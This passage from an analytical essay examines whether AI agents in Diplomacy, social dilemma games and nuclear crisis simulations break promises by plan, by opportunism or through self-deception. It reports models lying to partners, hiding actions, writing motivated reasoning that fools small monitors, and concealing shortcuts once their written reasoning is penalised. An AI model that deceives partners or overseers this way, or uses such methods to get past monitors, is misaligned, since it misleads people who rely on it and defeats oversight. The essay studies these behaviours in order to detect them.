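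A person who made up an excuse for a silence on purpose would be lying, and a person who came to believe the excuse might be deceiving themselves. CICERO probably learned from human messages that people often apologize for missing a message after a silence, as Zijlstra also suspects. Its language model had no record of why it had been silent. *AI Finds A Way* attributes the habit to reinforcement learning, but Meta did not train CICERO's language model on game results, so players' forgiveness could not have reinforced the excuse.

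Reinforcement learning may better explain the behaviour of Diplodocus, another Meta program, which plays a version of Diplomacy without messages, where players signal through their moves. In one game, Diplodocus, playing Italy, entered one of Zijlstra's Austrian home centres, normally an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly gave his units support that served no tactical purpose, which he took as an offer to cooperate. When he began to work with it and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack.

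Diplodocus learned its moves partly from results, so a friendly gesture could have gained value from the attacks it made possible, as message A did for Germany. We can't tell from one remembered game whether this happened, since support could also have scored well by leading to useful alliances. But the game is a better candidate for Branwen's argument than any of CICERO's broken promises. It isn't a case of self-deception, because Diplodocus could have made those moves without forecasting whether it would keep the peace.

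### What a better self-model would change

The optimist's prediction about better self-models leaves out two possibilities. A Germany that correctly foresees its attack could lie about it, but it could also say nothing, or decline to make the pact, as O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated people might. Its choice depends on what it gains from each option. If the penalty for betrayal is large enough, it could promise peace and keep its word.

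The optimist also suspected that tougher competition would eliminate agents that misjudge themselves, since in the real world such an agent would soon lose its money to scammers. This is a good argument about people, whose beliefs about themselves guide both what they say and what they do. It applies less well to CICERO, which largely ignored its old forecasts when it chose its orders. If a system states one forecast and acts on another, an error in the stated forecast does it little harm until its partners stop believing what it says. False self-forecasts might therefore survive competition longer in such a system than in a person.

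### Plans written before promises

Language models can write down their plans before they respond. If a model's private notes describe betraying someone before it makes them a promise, that is evidence of planned deception. If its notes describe keeping the promise and the betrayal appears only later, the model looks more like an opportunist.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. Each model kept a private strategic diary. The study tested four models for promise-breaking, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises the tested model made, and another checked whether its next orders kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. These figures are not comparable with CICERO's 0.8%, which counts broken commitments per message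 rather than per promise.

The models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player's unit or join an attack, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that a player can often stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas keeping a promise of support requires exactly the right order. In separate tests, the game rejected 6% to 14% of models' orders as invalid, so some of the supposed betrayals may have been failed attempts to help.

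The researchers compared the models' promises with their orders but not with their diaries, so the rates don't show how many betrayals were planned. Accounts of earlier games run by some of the same people suggest more about planning. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns. In one game, playing Italy, it told Germany they were allies while secretly arranging Germany's downfall. Anthropic's Claude models preferred peace even when this meant certain defeat.

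Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* reports that the winning model, which it calls "ChatGPT 3.0", wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". If the entry is accurate, the model planned the deception. But a model writing after the event could describe a lucky change of plan as a scheme. The organisers picked these episodes because they were striking, so the episodes don't show how often models plan to betray.

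Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, measured this directly in simpler games. Five agents played ten rounds together. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan, then announced an action to the others, and finally chose what to do. The researchers calculated

premeditation rate = broken announcements that already differed from the private plan / all broken announcements

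If Germany broke ten promises and had planned to break nine of them when it wrote its notes, its rate would be 90%.

One of the six games was the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill. Each gets 3 points if everyone orders a cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders an expensive one. A diner who orders an expensive meal while the other four order cheap ones gets 6.8 points and leaves the others with 1.8 each, so it helps to make the others think you will order a cheap meal. In groups of only GPT-5.2 agents, the agents broke 96.7% of their announcements, and more than 90% of those breaches were already in their plans.

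GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice. Only 4.5% of the announcements it broke in this game were premeditated. The share of announcements it broke rose from 10% in the first round to more than 30% by the fifth. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to leave the sacrifice to others once they showed they were willing to make it. This resembles Lewis's description of CICERO as meaning what it said and then changing its mind.

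The same model planned almost all of its breaches in one game and almost none in another. Whether it deceived on purpose therefore depended at least as much on the game as on the quality of its self-model, which the optimist expected to be decisive. GPT-5.2's wrong plans in the volunteer's dilemma are weak evidence of self-deception, because the notes it received when planning a new round included ratings of the other players' reliability but not its own. It may not have had the evidence it needed to correct its plans.

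Planned falsehoods did not always benefit the agents that told them. For ten rounds, GPT-5.2 agents told one another they would order cheaply, but all of them ordered expensively. They rated one another as untrustworthy and earned 2 points each, the same as if they had told the truth. Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in the opposite direction. They said they would order expensively and then ordered cheaply, which left everyone better off. Neither habit is easy to call deception under definitions that require a benefit to the deceiver, even though the agents wrote down their plans to say one thing and do another.

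When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 played together, about 90% of both models' first-round announcements were false, because they announced cheap orders and then placed expensive ones. By the fourth round, both announced their expensive orders truthfully. Their orders and earnings stayed the same throughout. False announcements were profitable when four Claude agents played with one Llama agent, because it tended to order cheaply when they said they would. The Llama agent averaged 0.02 points per round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents.

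The premeditation rates depend heavily on how Shi and colleagues asked for plans. They asked each agent what it planned to do and, separately, what it would say in public, which invites different answers. The agent then saw its plan again before it spoke and before it acted, which encourages it to follow the plan. Shi and colleagues accept that they measured self-reported premeditation and that a written plan may not reflect what the model computes. Researchers could test whether the plan affects the model's actions by replacing it with a plan to keep the promise and checking whether the model then keeps its promise.

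### Trust that becomes useful later

A model can also benefit from honesty that it did not plan to exploit. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model privately assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action.

At low stakes, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. As a crisis became more serious, it went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. Payne concludes that the model deliberately built trust to exploit it. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his summary of the study, quotes the model's private reasoning before one such move. The model wrote that its earlier responses had probably led its opponent to expect more restraint, and that "this dramatic escalation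 exploits that miscalculation".

This shows that Claude used its opponent's mistaken expectation when it escalated, but not that it had held back earlier to create that expectation. An opportunist would leave the same record, because it would stay honest while it had little to gain from surprise and notice its good reputation only when that became useful. To show that Claude built trust as part of a plan, Payne would need to find the plan in what Claude wrote during the turns when it was holding back.

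Payne also says that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint. In his example, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign. But it had signalled a campaign of exactly that size, and an accident built into the simulation turned the campaign into all-out war. Gemini had wrongly predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons, but the GPT-5.2 reasoning Payne quotes doesn't mention Gemini's prediction. It discusses GPT-5.2's weak military position and the approaching deadline. On this evidence, opportunism is the better description.

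Models also leave things out, as CICERO did. In the strategy game described in *Age of LLM* (2026), they announced that they were building missile silos much less often than they announced other routine actions, and covered it with talk about the economy, though nobody had told them to hide it. Yet they openly announced 48% of launches. *Age of LLM* does not claim that this proves a deliberate policy of secrecy. Like CICERO, the models may have learned from people which facts players don't volunteer.

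### Reasons for breaking the rules

These experiments compare plans with actions, but the reasoning that leads a model to a plan can also be biased. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner already favours a conclusion and emphasises the considerations that support it. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model, to write out its reasoning before answering.

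They trained it separately in five settings. In one, it earned reward for complying with harmful requests, such as explaining how to rob a bank. In each of the other four, it earned reward for consistently recommending one kind of option, either risky, safe, immediate or delayed. Training ran for ten rounds and followed the method of Williams and colleagues, using the best and worst of 16 responses to each question as examples.

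The researchers then tested the models with a "constitution", a set of principles that contradicted what they had learned. For example, a model trained to choose immediate rewards might be told to favour long-term benefit. As training progressed, the models followed the constitution less and wrote more arguments that their answers complied with it. One model wrote in its reasoning that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

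Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning on a scale from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers rated 50 examples on the same scale, and the two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. This is reasonable agreement for this kind of judgement, although the sample came from only one of the five settings.

Howe and Carroll also tested whether these arguments could fool a monitor, a model that checks another model's work. They asked the original Llama 3 8B whether each response followed the constitution, first showing it only the answer and then the reasoning as well. They counted the cases in which the monitor correctly reported a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. This count rose during training in all five settings. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the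 monitor, it never exceeded two in about 60 responses and did not rise.

In one of those rare cases, the model recommended an immediate reward although the constitution favoured long-term benefit, and argued that the user might not need the larger reward a year later. Gemini accepted this argument. The results with the small monitor matter in practice because companies often use small models as monitors, since they are fast and cheap. Adding a large monitor that sees only what the small one passes on would not help if the small one accepts the model's reasoning.

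The model's arguments are better explained as a by-product of training it towards certain answers and then asking it to justify them than as self-deception. Howe and Carroll introduced the constitution only after training, and no monitor read the model's reasoning before then. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward depended only on whether the model complied with the harmful request or recommended the right option, so it had nothing to gain during training by persuading a monitor that it was obeying a constitution. Mercier gave a similar explanation for biased beliefs in people, and it also fits the debaters who talked themselves into their assigned sides.

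The main instructions probably made the effect stronger, because in four of the settings the model had to say what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the constitution. When Howe and Carroll told the models to follow the constitution directly, the models obeyed more often, but motivated reasoning usually still increased with training. The researchers tested only one small model, ran each experiment once, and used training data that consistently rewarded the unwanted behaviour. They did not test what happens when only a few per cent of the examples reward it.

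Language models don't seem to reason like this merely because people do. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on language models without an assigned persona, and found that the models did not appear to show the human pattern. This is compatible with Howe and Carroll's result, because training had rewarded their models for reaching particular conclusions.

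### What written reasoning can hide

Written reasoning can mislead a reader in two ways. It may fail to describe how the model reached its answer, which researchers call being unfaithful, or it may accurately describe a biased process. Howe and Carroll stress that a model could sincerely follow its own distorted reasoning, so that its text is faithful and still misleads the monitor. If Germany writes "I expect to keep the peace" and is acting on that forecast, the note is faithful, but France would be wrong to rely on it.

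Training that penalises suspicious reasoning can make the problem worse. As Howe and Carroll note, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that a model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning can learn to hide a behaviour without giving it up. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model that no longer mentions its shortcuts may still compute everything it did before. It may instead make false forecasts of its own conduct, as the LessWrong sceptic suspected would happen if training removed the visible signs of deception from a system that gains by deceiving. The text alone can't show which has happened.

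A model's written reasoning is better evidence of how it reached its answer when the model needs that reasoning to solve the task. A model that has to work through a long calculation in writing can't easily leave out the steps that lead to its answer. Deciding whether to break a promise in a simple game may take very little calculation, so the model can write an explanation that plays no part in its decision. Howe and Carroll think their tasks did not require written reasoning, and leave open whether harder tasks would reduce motivated reasoning.

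### Looking inside

Researchers can inspect CICERO's planning without studying the inside of a neural network, because the planner works with explicit numbers. The optimist predicted that good tools would reveal CICERO weighing up its betrayals. Anyone who runs the code can already record the planner's score for each attack on its shortlist for the current turn. To check a forecast for the next turn, they could run the planner from the position CICERO expected. If CICERO forecast that the army would stay in the Ruhr but the planner chooses to attack, CICERO could have discovered its mistake by running the same calculation, but never did.

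A language model uses the same network to make promises, forecasts and decisions, and researchers would have to look for them in its internal activity. If a model playing Germany in a strategy game promises France peace and attacks a turn later, the four explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | What Germany computes when it promises | What would change the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunism | A plan to keep the peace | Changing that plan, but not the gain from a later attack |
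| Selection of statements by payoff | A preference for this wording, perhaps with no trace of the attack | Retraining without any gain from attacking |
| Self-deception | A forecast of peace, although it has information that points to an attack | Retraining with partners whom promises cannot influence |
| Planned deception | A plan to attack | Removing that plan |

Planned deception should be the easiest to find. Researchers could train a classifier to predict Germany's later attacks from its internal activity when it makes the promise. But the classifier might be relying on the position on the board, as an experienced human observer could, so the researchers would also have to alter the activity that seems to represent the attack and see whether Germany changes what it tells France, much as Bush and colleagues altered the plans of their puzzle-solving agent.

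If a system makes the same promise when the option to attack is removed, it probably wasn't planning to deceive. Training may still have favored reassuring phrases because they led to gains in the past, even if the system plans no attack when it uses them. To test this, researchers would have to change what the training rewards.

Self-deception requires both kinds of evidence. Suppose a model playing Germany privately forecasts a 5% chance that it will attack, but attacks in 60% of games. A classifier predicts these attacks well from the model's internal activity, and further tests show that the model uses the same information to choose its moves, so it has evidence against its own forecast. The researchers then train another copy with partners who respond at random, whatever it promises. This copy is in the same position as the borrowers who know that a coin toss will decide whether they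 get the key.

If the new copy also attacks in 60% of games but forecasts 40%, then 20 points of the original error are ordinary misprediction, and the other 35 depend on having someone to persuade. If it also forecasts 5%, persuasion explains none of the error. The LessWrong sceptic wanted a tool that could recognise self-deception without simulating how the agent deals with others, and the optimist asked why researchers shouldn't just run the simulation. They probably do need to run it to detect self-deception, because a false forecast kept for its usefulness can look exactly like a simple mistake when researchers inspect the finished network.

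Howe and Carroll recommend monitoring methods that use internal activity, which may be harder for motivated reasoning to fool, but they did not try any. Researchers could start by modifying their experiment to add the constitution during training. They could reward two groups of models in the same way for their answers, but also reward one group when a monitor approves of its reasoning. If only that group came to misjudge whether its answers followed the constitution, and its internal activity still distinguished violations from compliance, the result would be much closer to what Trivers described.
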